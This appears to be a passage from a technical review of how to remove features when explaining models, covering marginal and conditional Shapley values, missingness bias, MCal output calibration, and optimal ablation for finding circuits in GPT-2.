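$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0)+(1-0)\big] = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0,$$

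and under conditional sampling,

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big] = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big] = 0.4 .$$

The second column gets 40% of the credit although the model never uses it. For the row (1, −1), the conditional values are 1.4 and −0.4, so the unused column appears to lower the output.

Correlation also moves credit between columns that the model does use. For the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ and the row (1, 1, 1), with standard normal columns, marginal sampling gives credits of 1, 2 and 3. If the last two columns have a correlation of 0.8, conditional sampling gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6.

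The result also depends on how we summarise the outputs. If we mask one column at a time instead of computing Shapley values, conditional sampling gives the first column a drop of only 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because the second column largely reveals the masked value. With a perfect correlation, the drop would be zero even though the first column is the only one the model uses.

### Removal as an intervention

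Janzing and colleagues think the 0.4 is a mistake. They distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into the program. An applicant's age and the number in the age field are normally the same, but an analyst can change that number without changing the applicant's age or the other fields. The program responds only to the values in its fields, so to find out how much it depends on one field, we should set that field and let the others vary as they usually do.

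In the notation of Judea Pearl's theory of causation, $\text{do}(X_S = x_S)$ means that someone sets the columns in $S$ to these values, as opposed to observing that they have them. With the program's inputs as the causes and its output as the effect,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid \text{do}(X_S = x_S)\big] = v_{\text{marg}}(S).$$

On this view, marginal sampling is therefore the right calculation, and Kernel SHAP's use of it as an approximation is better than the definition it was meant to approximate. We don't need to know what causes what outside the computer to make this argument, because we already know that a program's inputs cause its output.

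In their example, the used and unused columns are always equal, so conditional sampling splits the credit evenly between them. Adding more unused copies shrinks the used column's share, which falls to one tenth with nine unused copies. The explanation of a fixed model thus depends on how many irrelevant columns the analyst includes, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know how the model works.

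In one experiment, Janzing and colleagues repeatedly picked four columns from smartphone recordings of human activity, fitted a linear model that predicted one column from the other three, and compared both kinds of Shapley value with the "true" attribution $w_i(x_i - \mathbb{E}[X_i])$. Marginal sampling came closer, but this was almost certain to happen because, for a linear model, this expression is the marginal Shapley value. The simulations by Aas and colleagues have a similar problem, but favor conditional sampling. Their estimators beat Kernel SHAP when the columns are strongly correlated, but they define the true Shapley values by conditional sampling. These experiments show how accurately each method estimates its own target, but they give no reason to prefer one target over the other.

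### The problem of impossible inputs

Marginal sampling can produce rows that rarely or never occur in real data. In the two-column example, real rows with a 1 in the first column have a second column that averages 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Only about one in 740 of these rows has a second value below −1, but marginal sampling draws such a value about one time in six. This doesn't matter if the model ignores the second column. But a neural network that uses both columns has learned almost nothing about such rows, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary.

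Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, consider unrealistic inputs the clearest reason to avoid marginal sampling. For handwritten digits, this method splices pixels from one digit into another and produces images that don't look like any digit. The researchers found that the network made sensible predictions on such images only when nearly all the original pixels remained, so the explanation depended mainly on masks that hid very little.

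They also tested the two versions on synthetic data with a known answer. The data had 10,000 rows and 20 columns. In 99% of the rows, every column was a noisy reading of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five columns were readings of the opposite value, which made the row an outlier. An isolation forest, an outlier detector built from decision trees, identified all the outliers. A good explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five columns. Marginal sampling failed on a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and on two thirds at the highest. Conditional sampling failed far less often.

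Frye and colleagues attribute the errors to uncontrolled model behaviour on unfamiliar inputs, but the forest's outputs may have been reasonable. About half of the replacement rows have the opposite hidden value, so splicing them in mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, and such a row is an outlier under the rule that generated the data. The explanation then compares the original outlier with many artificial ones, which makes it hard to see what is unusual about the original. Either way, the result counts against marginal sampling for outlier detection. The experiment slightly favours conditional sampling, though, because Frye and colleagues knew the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

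Researchers also disagree about how to explain models that differ only on unrealistic inputs. If two columns are always equal, a model that uses the first and a model that uses the second give the same output on every real row. Conditional sampling gives both models the same explanation, while marginal sampling gives all the credit to the column each model uses. Frye and colleagues regard the conditional result as correct because the two models behave the same on the data. But if the columns come from two sensors and one of them might fail, an engineer would want to know which one the model uses.

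Because marginal sampling relies on off-distribution inputs, it also leaves explanations open to manipulation.

### What the laws of probability require

Covert and colleagues give a more formal argument for conditional sampling. They interpret $v(S)$ as an estimate of the outcome by someone who knows only the components in $S$. Estimates for different sets must then be consistent with each other. For example, the estimate given only a person's age must equal the average of the estimates given age and income, weighted by how common each income is at that age. They prove that, for a given model and a given distribution of inputs, only conditional sampling from that distribution satisfies such requirements. In the two-column example, marginal sampling gives an estimate of 0 from the second column alone, although the correlation implies 0.8.

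The theorem does not determine which distribution to use. A fixed reference also satisfies the laws of probability if we assume that every row equals the reference, and so does drawing each column separately if we assume that all columns are independent. To justify conditional sampling from the real data, we have to add that the assumed distribution should be the actual one. We also have to accept that $v(S)$ is an estimate from partial knowledge. Janzing and colleagues instead treat it as the result of an experiment on a program, and the result of setting the age field need not match what we would infer from knowing a person's age.

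If the model is as good as possible, conditional sampling makes $v(S)$ the true probability of the outcome given the components in $S$. The Shapley values then describe how informative each component is about the outcome. Frye and colleagues checked this on survey data about drug use, with a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes/no answers about other drugs. They trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 subsets of answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original forest. This property is useful, but it also shows how much these values reflect the data rather than the particular forest. Covert and colleagues accept that other ways of removing features may be better for users who want to know how a model calculates its predictions.

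### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither marginal nor conditional sampling is right in general. Marginal sampling, which is "true to the model", suits people who want to know how a particular model works, while conditional sampling, which is "true to the data", suits people who use a model to learn about the world. They illustrate this with two applications.

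The first concerns applicants who want to lower their predicted risk of defaulting on a loan. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting from the top. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they ranked features by marginal Shapley values.

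This test favours marginal sampling by design. The log odds in a logistic regression are linear in the features, so a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change that results from setting it to its mean. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature while everything else stays the same, which is often unrealistic. Still, it shows that conditional sampling can lead an applicant to put effort into changing something that has little or no effect on the decision.

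The second application is identifying the genes that determine how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from patients, but simulated the drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. They fitted a Lasso model and ranked the genes. However far down the list they counted, the conditional ranking contained more of the 40 genes. Lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others, which may include the gene that matters. Conditional sampling gives the dropped genes some credit.

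However, marginal Shapley values for an Elastic Net model found about as many of the true genes as conditional values for the Lasso model. Elastic Net is a relative of Lasso that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting it took seconds, while the calculations for conditional sampling took six hours. A researcher who can choose the model may therefore not need conditional sampling to find the true genes.

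A third example concerns discrimination. Chen and colleagues predicted five-year mortality for 25,535 people in a US health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not in the model, and marginal sampling gave it no credit. Conditional sampling gave it credit once they added it to the list of columns to explain, mostly by taking credit from the other columns. Conditional sampling could similarly reveal that a lending model tracks a protected attribute through other columns, even though the attribute itself is excluded. An auditor would then want the kind of warning that looked like a false alarm in the case for Baseline Shapley. But the credit shows only that the attribute correlates with something the model uses, and as Chen and colleagues note, an ordinary correlation analysis can detect that too.

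An explanation can be true to the data without identifying causes. Under conditional sampling, a gene that merely accompanies a causal gene also gets credit. Marginal sampling does not solve this, because it changes the model's inputs, not the patient. *Null importance* (2026) distinguishes causal relevance from statistical association and from usefulness for prediction. It defines a feature as causally irrelevant if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the outcome the same. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses such interventions to calculate feature importance. Average outcomes under these interventions are harder to estimate than conditional averages, which a researcher can learn by training a model on the kept columns, although the two are equal in some cases.

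### Filling in images and text

For images, nobody can search a data set for photographs that match the visible pixels, but a generative model can fill the hidden regions with plausible content. Chang and colleagues did this in 2018 with FIDO-CA, which searches for a set of regions that preserves the prediction. In 2019, Agarwal and Nguyen added generative filling to three existing methods, including LIME, and Covert and colleagues report that this improved the methods' performance on numerous metrics. A perfect generative model would sample from the true conditional distribution, but a single sample per mask would still give only a noisy estimate of the average.

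Real generative models are imperfect, and their errors affect the explanation. Frye and colleagues measured this by comparing the model's output on a complete row with its average output after the masked columns were filled in. The squared error cannot reach zero, because the kept columns don't fully determine the rest. On the drug survey, they could calculate the lowest possible error directly, and it was 0.0436. Marginal sampling scored 0.0634 and the generative model 0.0536, which closed only about half of the gap to the lowest possible error. On handwritten digits, the generative model scored 0.0257, much better than 0.0448 for marginal sampling. But a network trained to predict the output directly from the visible pixels reached 0.0121, so a good part of the generative model's error was avoidable.

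For text, a masked language model such as BERT can supply the replacements because it is trained to predict hidden words from their context. The analyst hides a word, fills the gap with each of the model's predictions, and averages the classifier's outputs, weighting each by the probability of the replacement word. This avoids strings such as "I movie", which deletion produces. It also makes the explanation depend on what a second model has learned about language.

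The sentiment model rates the earlier review, "not bad film", at 0.8. Suppose it rates "not good film" at 0.1, and we hide the word "bad". If the filler picks "bad" and "good" with equal probability, the average output is 0.45, so hiding "bad" lowers the output by 0.35. If a better filler accounts for how common the phrase "not bad" is and picks "bad" with probability 0.9, the average is 0.73 and the drop is only 0.07. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general problem. Changing the filler cut the word's importance to a fifth, although the sentiment model stayed the same.

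The small drop correctly shows that "bad" adds little information to its context, since a reader could have guessed the word, but it misleads anyone asking whether the classifier uses it. Preventing the filler from suggesting the original word would not solve the problem, because only "good" would remain. The drop would then jump to 0.7, which measures the effect of replacing "bad" with its opposite.

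## The case for making the model able to read masked inputs

Fixed fillers and fillers drawn from data both leave the model unchanged. Some researchers think the problem lies more in the model than in the filler, because most models are never trained on masked inputs and so don't learn how to respond to them. They would change the model or correct its outputs so that it treats a masked component as missing information, which they expect to make the choice of filler matter much less.

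Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, fine-tuned a vision transformer, which takes image patches as input, as a language model takes words, to recognise tumours in brain scans. The model classified a complete scan as "tumour", and did the same when they kept only some of the relevant patches. When they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumour visible, the prediction changed to "healthy". A perturbation method would therefore count the irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour. Black patches mostly shifted predictions towards "healthy", even when the researchers left the centre of the image, where a tumour is most likely to be, unmasked.

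### Measuring missingness bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without masking. Let $p_k$ be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class $k$, and $q_k$ the share of randomly masked inputs. The bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of frequencies:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}.$$

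The bias is zero when the frequencies match. Suppose the model predicts each of two classes for half of the complete inputs. With natural logarithms, a shift from 50/50 to 22/78 gives a bias of about 0.17, a shift to 43/57 gives 0.01, and a shift to 48/52 gives 0.0008.

Sridhar and colleagues credit the measure to Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), who studied the same kind of shift in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* but measured it differently. They recorded how evenly predictions were spread over the classes, how often masking changed a prediction, and how closely the new prediction was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning.

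They tested ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 10,000 photographs from the ImageNet collection. With half of each picture blacked out, the predictions were concentrated in a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network seemed to be classifying the pattern of black squares. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, and with a quarter of the picture hidden, most were unrelated to the photograph. Filling the patches with average or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the bias, but the photographs were still roughly recognisable when blurred all over, so blurring had not really hidden their content.

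This seriously affected LIME. Jain and colleagues explained each prediction once with each of eight filler colours, then compared the top-ranked patches for every pair of colours. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed barely more than lists of random patches would.

### Dropping patches

A vision transformer can process a masked image without fillers. It cuts the image into patches, attaches a position to each, and passes them to attention layers that accept any number of patches. An analyst can therefore drop the masked patches before the attention layers, and the remaining patches keep their original positions. A convolutional network needs a complete grid of pixels, so an analyst can't drop masked pixels in the same way.

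When Jain and colleagues dropped patches from a small vision transformer, its predictions stayed evenly spread over the classes. It usually kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture missing, and when the answer changed, the new one tended to be related. Part of this robustness comes from the architecture, because the transformer also did much better than ResNet-50 when both received pictures with parts blacked out. Dropping the patches instead of blacking them out improved the transformer's results further.

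When patches are dropped, LIME's explanation can't vary with the filler colour because there is no filler. Jain and colleagues provide more convincing evidence with a test in which they removed the top-ranked patches and counted how many predictions changed. They compared rankings from the model's own explanations, a copy trained from a different random seed, and the other architecture, along with random rankings. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On the transformer, its own rankings changed predictions fastest, followed by its copy's, while the ResNet and random rankings had little effect.

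*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian, 2023) describes a counterpart for convolutional networks called layer masking, which masks and pads the input of every layer so that the network uses only the visible regions. With layer masking, ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% on ImageNet with up to half of each image removed.

Sridhar and colleagues saw much less benefit on medical data. On one set of images, a vision transformer had a missingness bias of 0.150 when it ignored the masked patches, compared with 0.170 when they were replaced with black. They note that nobody knows how this bias depends on the data's variety and the model's architecture, so the ImageNet results may not carry over to scans.

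A built-in way to skip a component can do harm. XGBoost, a popular tree-based model for tables, sends missing values down a default branch at each split. If the training table had no missing values, nothing in the data determined which branch that should be. On one medical table, using this feature raised the bias from 0.102 to 0.213. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability of machine learning models under missing data*, likewise report that letting XGBoost handle missing values can make explanations substantially worse than filling in those values first.

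### Training on masked inputs

The obvious remedy is to include masked inputs in the training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) argues for this with a simple example. Suppose we train BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, and explain each prediction by comparing the output for the word with the output for the mask token. The sentiment data contained no labeled mask tokens, so the output for the mask token depends largely on the starting weights, the random seed and the training settings.

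People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, not the effects of the random seed. Hase and colleagues call an explanation that violates this expectation "socially misaligned", a term they take from Jacovi and Goldberg. They think social misalignment is a better objection to strange inputs than the usual one, that we cannot tell whether the output changed because information was lost or because the input was strange. They reply that there is no ambiguity for a single trained model, because replacing the words caused the change.

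The training method adds to each batch a second copy of every text, with the same label but only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average across six data sets, while accuracy on masked texts rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between fillers almost disappeared, which is the best evidence that the fault lies mainly in the model.

Without this training, the choice of filler mattered a lot. The mask token and an attention mask, which makes the model ignore the hidden words, worked best. Averaging over words suggested by a language model was often more than ten points worse, a surprising result given the case for realistic replacements. However, Hase and colleagues used accuracy to judge how unfamiliar the masked texts were to the model. A fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning, as "good" does in "not good film", which lowers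 accuracy even though the text is ordinary.

Explanations of the retrained models often scored worse on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. With a random search for the best words, comprehensiveness fell by up to 24 points. Hase and colleagues argue that the earlier scores were too good because strange inputs make it easy to push a model's confidence to 0 or 1. If they are right, missingness bias can make an explanation look more faithful than it is.

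This training also affects what the explanation measures. The loss is lowest when the model outputs the probability of the label given the visible words, which is the quantity that conditional sampling estimates. The model therefore learns to infer what it can about the hidden words. In the earlier example, the model returns its first column and ignores its second, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.8. If we retrain it on masked rows, it will learn to use the second column whenever the first is missing. The second column will then get 40% of the credit for the row (1, 1), as it does under conditional sampling.

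### Mask tokens with a trained meaning

Some language models learn from masked text from the start. Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs described in August 2026, is a masked-diffusion model. During training, a random share $t$ of the words, anywhere from none to all, gives way to a mask token, and the model has to restore them. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, use the same token as the reference. If $\ell_y(x)$ is the score for an output word $y$, the attribution of input word $i$ is

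$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked. They require explanations to satisfy a condition called *validity*, which means that the model must have trained on the kind of change that the explanation uses. Zero vectors and arbitrary fillers generally fail this condition in a standard model, whereas the mask token in Steerling-8B meets it by design.

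Madsen and colleagues describe the mask token as a learned representation of "no information at this position". But in training it always stands for a word that the model must recover, so it marks a word as unknown rather than absent. A small attribution may therefore mean only that the word was easy to guess, as with "bad" in "not bad film".

Validity also doesn't guarantee that the attributions predict what happens when several words are masked together, which Madsen and colleagues treat as a separate condition. If two words carry the same information, masking either one alone may have no effect, even if the model was trained on masked inputs. This approach also can't help an analyst who has to explain a model that somebody else has already trained.

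### Correcting the outputs with MCal

Sridhar and colleagues propose a cheaper remedy, MCal, which leaves the model's weights alone and corrects its outputs. A classifier with $m$ classes produces $m$ raw scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. Let $s(x')$ be the logits for a masked input $x'$. MCal applies an affine map, which multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant vector:

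$$R(s) = Ws + b, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{m \times m},\; b \in \mathbb{R}^m .$$

Suppose the model gives a masked input a logit of 1 for "tumour" and 2 for "healthy", so the predicted probability of a tumour is 0.27. If the map adds 1.5 to the "tumour" logit, that probability rises to 0.62 and the prediction changes to "tumour".

To find $W$ and $b$, the method takes pairs of a complete input $x$ and a masked version $x'$. It fits the corrected output for $x'$ to the class $c(x)$ that the model itself predicted for $x$. With $u = W s(x') + b$, the cross-entropy loss is

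$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')}\Big[\log \sum_k e^{u_k} - u_{c(x)}\Big].$$

The first term is a convex function of $u$ and the second is linear. Since $u$ is affine in $W$ and $b$, the whole loss is convex in them, so any local minimum is also a global one. With four classes there are only 20 numbers to learn, and every training run took five seconds or less in tests with different amounts of data. The convexity guarantee does not extend to the KL measure, which Sridhar and colleagues could not minimise by gradient methods because predicted classes change in jumps.

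Missingness bias varies with the share of components masked, so they recommend fitting a separate map for each masking rate and using the one closest to the input's rate. For images they used 16 rates, from 0/16 to 15/16. This complicates Shapley values, because adding a component changes the masking rate. The two outputs being compared may then pass through different maps, and part of the component's apparent effect may come from the change of map.

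MCal also has no access to the image. If the model gives the same logits for a masked scan that shows the tumour and one that hides it, MCal must produce the same output for both. It can correct a systematic shift but not recover evidence that the model failed to use.

### How well MCal works

Sridhar and colleagues tested MCal on eight medical data sets. They used vision transformers for three image sets, the language model Llama-3.1-8B for two sets of exam questions, and XGBoost for three tabular sets. On the brain scans, one of the image sets, retraining gave the lowest bias of all the methods, 0.00067. The table below compares other methods on another image set and one tabular set.

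| Method | Bias, images | Bias, table |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.170 | 0.102 |
| Built-in handling of missing parts | 0.150 | 0.213 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.165 | 0.102 |
| Separate scaling for each class | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| MCal | 0.0088 | 0.00002 |

MCal reduced the bias to a small fraction of its original value on both the image sets and the tables. It also beat retraining, which left a bias of more than 0.02 on each of the two image sets and more than 0.005 on every table. But the comparison favours MCal, because it had a separate map for each masking rate, while the retrained models learned from inputs with each component masked with probability 1/2. With a single map for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining.

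We learn little from the comparison with temperature scaling, because it divides all the logits by the same positive number and so never changes the predicted class. It therefore cannot reduce a measure based on predicted classes. The small difference in the image column is presumably due to random variation in the masks.

There is less evidence that MCal improves the explanations themselves. On the brain scans, LIME and SHAP explanations had better sufficiency scores after correction. But MCal trains the outputs for masked inputs to match the original prediction, so sufficiency would probably improve even for a poor explanation. Sridhar and colleagues also found that masking the top-ranked patches had less effect on the corrected model. They count this as a gain in robustness, though Hase and colleagues would count it as a loss of comprehensiveness. In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, MCal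 shifted importance towards medically relevant words such as "hematuria" (blood in the urine), but Sridhar and colleagues say that experts still need to check such results.

In *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) also correct outputs afterwards, but they focus on confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports a probability of 0.8. They found that models are often poorly calibrated on masked inputs, and proved that this harms explanations. Their method, ReCalX, restores calibration while preserving the model's original predictions. The corrected explanations agreed better with human perception and with the location of objects. That is encouraging, but a model may rely on the background, in which case a faithful explanation would point away from the object.

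### Do matching class frequencies show that absence is read correctly?

The KL value can be low even when there are many errors. Suppose a model labels 60 of 100 scans "tumour" and the other 40 "healthy". If masking changes 20 of the "tumour" labels to "healthy" and 20 of the "healthy" labels to "tumour", the split is still 60 to 40 and the bias is zero, although 40 predictions have changed.

The measure can also penalise a model that responds correctly. If we mask an entire scan, the model's best prediction is a 60% probability of a tumour, which is the overall frequency. It then predicts the class "tumour" for every fully masked scan, and the bias is log(1/0.6), or about 0.51.

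We could avoid the second problem by comparing average probabilities instead of predicted classes. A model that correctly estimates its own full-scan prediction from the visible part would then score zero, because these estimates average to the overall frequencies. But a model that ignores the visible part and always reports 60% would also score zero, so this score can rule out one kind of bias but does not show that the model uses the visible part.

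Accuracy on masked inputs is better evidence. It rose at all masking rates in the three data sets for which Sridhar and colleagues plotted it, one each for images, text and tables. A more direct test would check that the output falls when a mask hides the tumour and stays high when a mask of the same size leaves it visible. The brain-scan classifier failed the second part of this test, and an overall frequency does not show whether a correction has fixed that failure.

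### Is it still the same model?

A retrained model is a different model, and its explanations may not apply to the original. Researchers raised this objection to retraining as a test of explanations, but it also applies to retraining as a way of producing them. Equal accuracy doesn't resolve the objection. Madsen and colleagues point out that two models that perform equally well can have contradictory explanations for the same input. For instance, in the two-column example, the original and retrained models make the same predictions on every complete row, but only the retrained one uses the second column when the first is missing.

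Hase and colleagues would avoid the problem by deploying the model trained on masked inputs, so that the model being explained is the one in use. This is a good solution for a developer who can accept a small loss of accuracy. Hase and colleagues also object to scoring explanations with a separate model trained to read masked inputs, because the scores may not show how faithful the explanations are to the model in use.

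Jain and colleagues argue that vision transformers do not need retraining. They retrained one with half of the patches dropped and found that it responded to missing patches much as the original did, so an analyst can explain the original directly. ResNet-50, however, changed considerably when they retrained it with blacked-out patches. Their argument therefore holds for the transformers they tested, but the weak results on medical images are a reason to check each new model before relying on it.

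MCal keeps the original weights, but Sridhar and colleagues expect users to deploy the corrected model, so the correction can change decisions as well as explanations. They report that it does not reduce accuracy on complete inputs, but individual predictions can still change. An analyst could instead apply the correction only to masked inputs and leave every real decision as it was. The explanation would then describe the original model plus a rule for interpreting its outputs on masked inputs. Someone who wants to know why a bank's model rejected an application last year could accept that explanation if the analyst discloses the rule. An explanation of a model retrained since then would not answer their question.

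## The case for optimising the reference

Analysts usually choose a reference, such as black pixels or the column mean, by convention. They can instead state what a good reference should achieve and compute the value that achieves it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) does this mainly for parts inside a language model, such as attention heads. Convention helps little there, because nobody knows what a neutral output from such a part would look like.

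Their method, *optimal ablation*, leaves the model's weights unchanged. Another drawback of retraining, in their view, is that a network trained with parts missing tends to spread its computation over many parts, which makes it harder to find out what each part does.

### The question and the loss gap

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have performed a task, at best, without a given component. A task here is a set of inputs of one kind, such as sentences that end just before a person's name. Performance is how closely the outputs match the original model's, whether or not the original outputs are correct.

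Let $A(x)$ be the component's value on input $x$, and let $f_A(x, a)$ be the model's output when we overwrite that value with $a$ and leave everything else as it is. If $R$ is the replacement and $L$ measures the distance between two outputs, for example by KL divergence, the *loss gap* is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_A(X, R),\, f(X)\big)\big],$$

averaged over inputs $X$ from the task and over any randomness in $R$. A large gap means the component matters. Researchers commonly use four replacements:

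- *zero ablation* sets the component to zero;
- *mean ablation* sets it to its average over the task;
- *resample ablation* uses the value it had on another, randomly chosen input, like marginal sampling;
- *counterfactual ablation* uses the value it has on an altered copy of the same input, in which the analyst has changed only the information that the task depends on.

The first three are *total* ablations, meaning that $R$ is independent of $X$ and so carries no information about the input. Counterfactual ablation is *partial*, because the altered copy shares most of its words with the original. Conditional sampling is also partial by this definition, since its replacements depend on the kept components.

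### Deletion and spoofing

Replacing a component can worsen a model's performance by removing the information that the component carried (*deletion*) or by introducing false information (*spoofing*). The false information may make the model treat the input as a different one, or it may contradict the information in the other components and push the model into a state that never occurred in training.

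Suppose a classifier has two equally common inputs, assigns each a different label with probability 1, and relies entirely on one component to tell them apart. If we only delete the component's information, the sensible output is 50/50, and its KL divergence from the original output is log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the component's value from the other input, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label, and the divergence is infinite. Both replacements remove the same information, so the difference in divergence is due to spoofing.

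This distinction is more precise than the usual complaint about off-distribution inputs, because the value taken from the other input is normal for this classifier and still does the most damage.

### The optimal constant

Every total ablation deletes all the information in the component. If one of them produces a larger gap than another, the excess must therefore come from spoofing, and the smallest gap is the best available measure of deletion. Optimal ablation uses the constant that gives the smallest gap:

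$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f_A(X, a),\, f(X)\big)\big].$$

No random replacement can do better, as a short proof shows. In a total ablation, $R$ is independent of $X$, so we can first average the loss over inputs for each value of $R$ and then average over $R$:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_R\big[g(R)\big] \;\ge\; g(a^*) = \Delta_{\text{opt}}.$$

The inequality holds because an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it. The proof does not cover partial ablations, which can leak useful information about the input.

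Choosing a filler by its $R^2$ was a mistake in the "not bad film" example because the filler changed the outputs the surrogate had to match. Here the target is always the original model's output on the unaltered input, so gaps under different references are comparable.

There is no formula for $a^*$ in a real network, so Li and Janson search for it by gradient descent. They start with a constant equal to the component's mean, run the model on a small batch of inputs with the component overwritten by that constant, and compute how the loss would change if each entry of the constant moved slightly. They then move the constant in the direction that lowers the loss and repeat with a new batch. The proof applies to the exact minimum, which this search may not find.

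### Two toy cases

Suppose $A$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $L$ is the squared difference between outputs. The table gives the loss gap for two models, one that outputs $A^2$ and one that outputs $A$.

| Replacement | Gap if the output is $A^2$ | Gap if the output is $A$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 |
| Resample | 0 | 2 |
| Optimal constant | 0 | 1 |

The first model always outputs 1, regardless of the sign of $A$. Replacing $A$ with its mean of 0, a value that $A$ never takes, changes the output to 0, and the whole gap of 1 is due to spoofing. Resampling replaces $A$ with +1 or −1, either of which gives the right output, and the optimal constant can be either of them.

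In the second model, only the sign matters. A resampled value has the wrong sign half the time, and each error gives a squared loss of $2^2 = 4$, so the gap is 2. A constant $a$ has an average loss of $a^2 + 1$, which is smallest at $a = 0$, where it equals 1. The mean is therefore optimal in this model, and half of the resampling gap is spoofing.

Li and Janson show that the mean is optimal for squared loss when the output is linear in the component and the component varies independently of the rest of the model. Later layers of a network are rarely linear, so neither the mean nor resampling is safe in general.

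The first model also shows how the search can fail. The loss for a constant $a$ is $(a^2-1)^2$, whose slope is zero at $a = 0$, so gradient descent starting from the true mean of zero would never move. A mean estimated from data would seldom be exactly zero, so gradient descent starting from it would usually move away.

### Results on GPT-2

Li and Janson's first test used GPT-2-small, a language model from 2019, and a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For counterfactual ablation, they replaced the names with other names chosen at random. They measured the loss gap for each of 156 components, which were the attention heads and the MLP blocks (layers that process each word position separately).

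| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resample | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

The optimal gap is much smaller than the zero, mean and resample gaps, although the proof guarantees only that it is no larger. For the median component, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap, so zero ablation here mostly measures damage done by the zeros.

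The rank correlation is better evidence, because nothing in the definition guarantees it. Its weakness is that it compares optimal ablation with counterfactual ablation, which Li and Janson regard as probably the best of the earlier methods but also criticise. The two methods also produce gaps of different sizes, averaging 0.0296 over all components for counterfactual ablation and 0.0035 for optimal ablation. Since the median ratio is close to 1, a minority of components must have far larger gaps under counterfactual ablation. The inserted names could be the reason, because another person's name gives the model false information as well as removing the original information.

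Optimal ablation is also easier to apply to new tasks, because a learned constant doesn't require a second prompt. Counterfactual ablation does, and it works well only if the two prompts match word for word except at a few positions. An analyst studying negation might compare "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of", but the extra word shifts every later word by one position, so most positions would receive values that belong to a different word.

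In a test of factual recall in the larger GPT-2-XL, the reference affected where the model seemed to process a fact. The standard procedure, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, corrupts the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restores the original values of a few layers and measures how much of the lost probability of "Paris" comes back. Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with random noise, whereas Li and Janson used an optimal constant. With noise, restoring five neighbouring attention layers at the last word recovered at most 20.2% of the lost probability. With the constant, restoring layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6%, while restoring the middle layers recovered almost nothing. The constant gives a more localised result, but the true location is unknown, so the test cannot show that this result is more accurate.

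### Circuits

A *circuit* is a small part of a network that is supposed to perform a task on its own. Researchers test one by ablating everything outside it and measuring how well the circuit reproduces the model's outputs, so the reference stands in for most of the network. Li and Janson searched for circuits in GPT-2-small, which has 32,491 connections by their count. Their search learns which connections to keep, and they compared references at a circuit size of 1,000 connections. The best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation, and 88% lower than under resampling.

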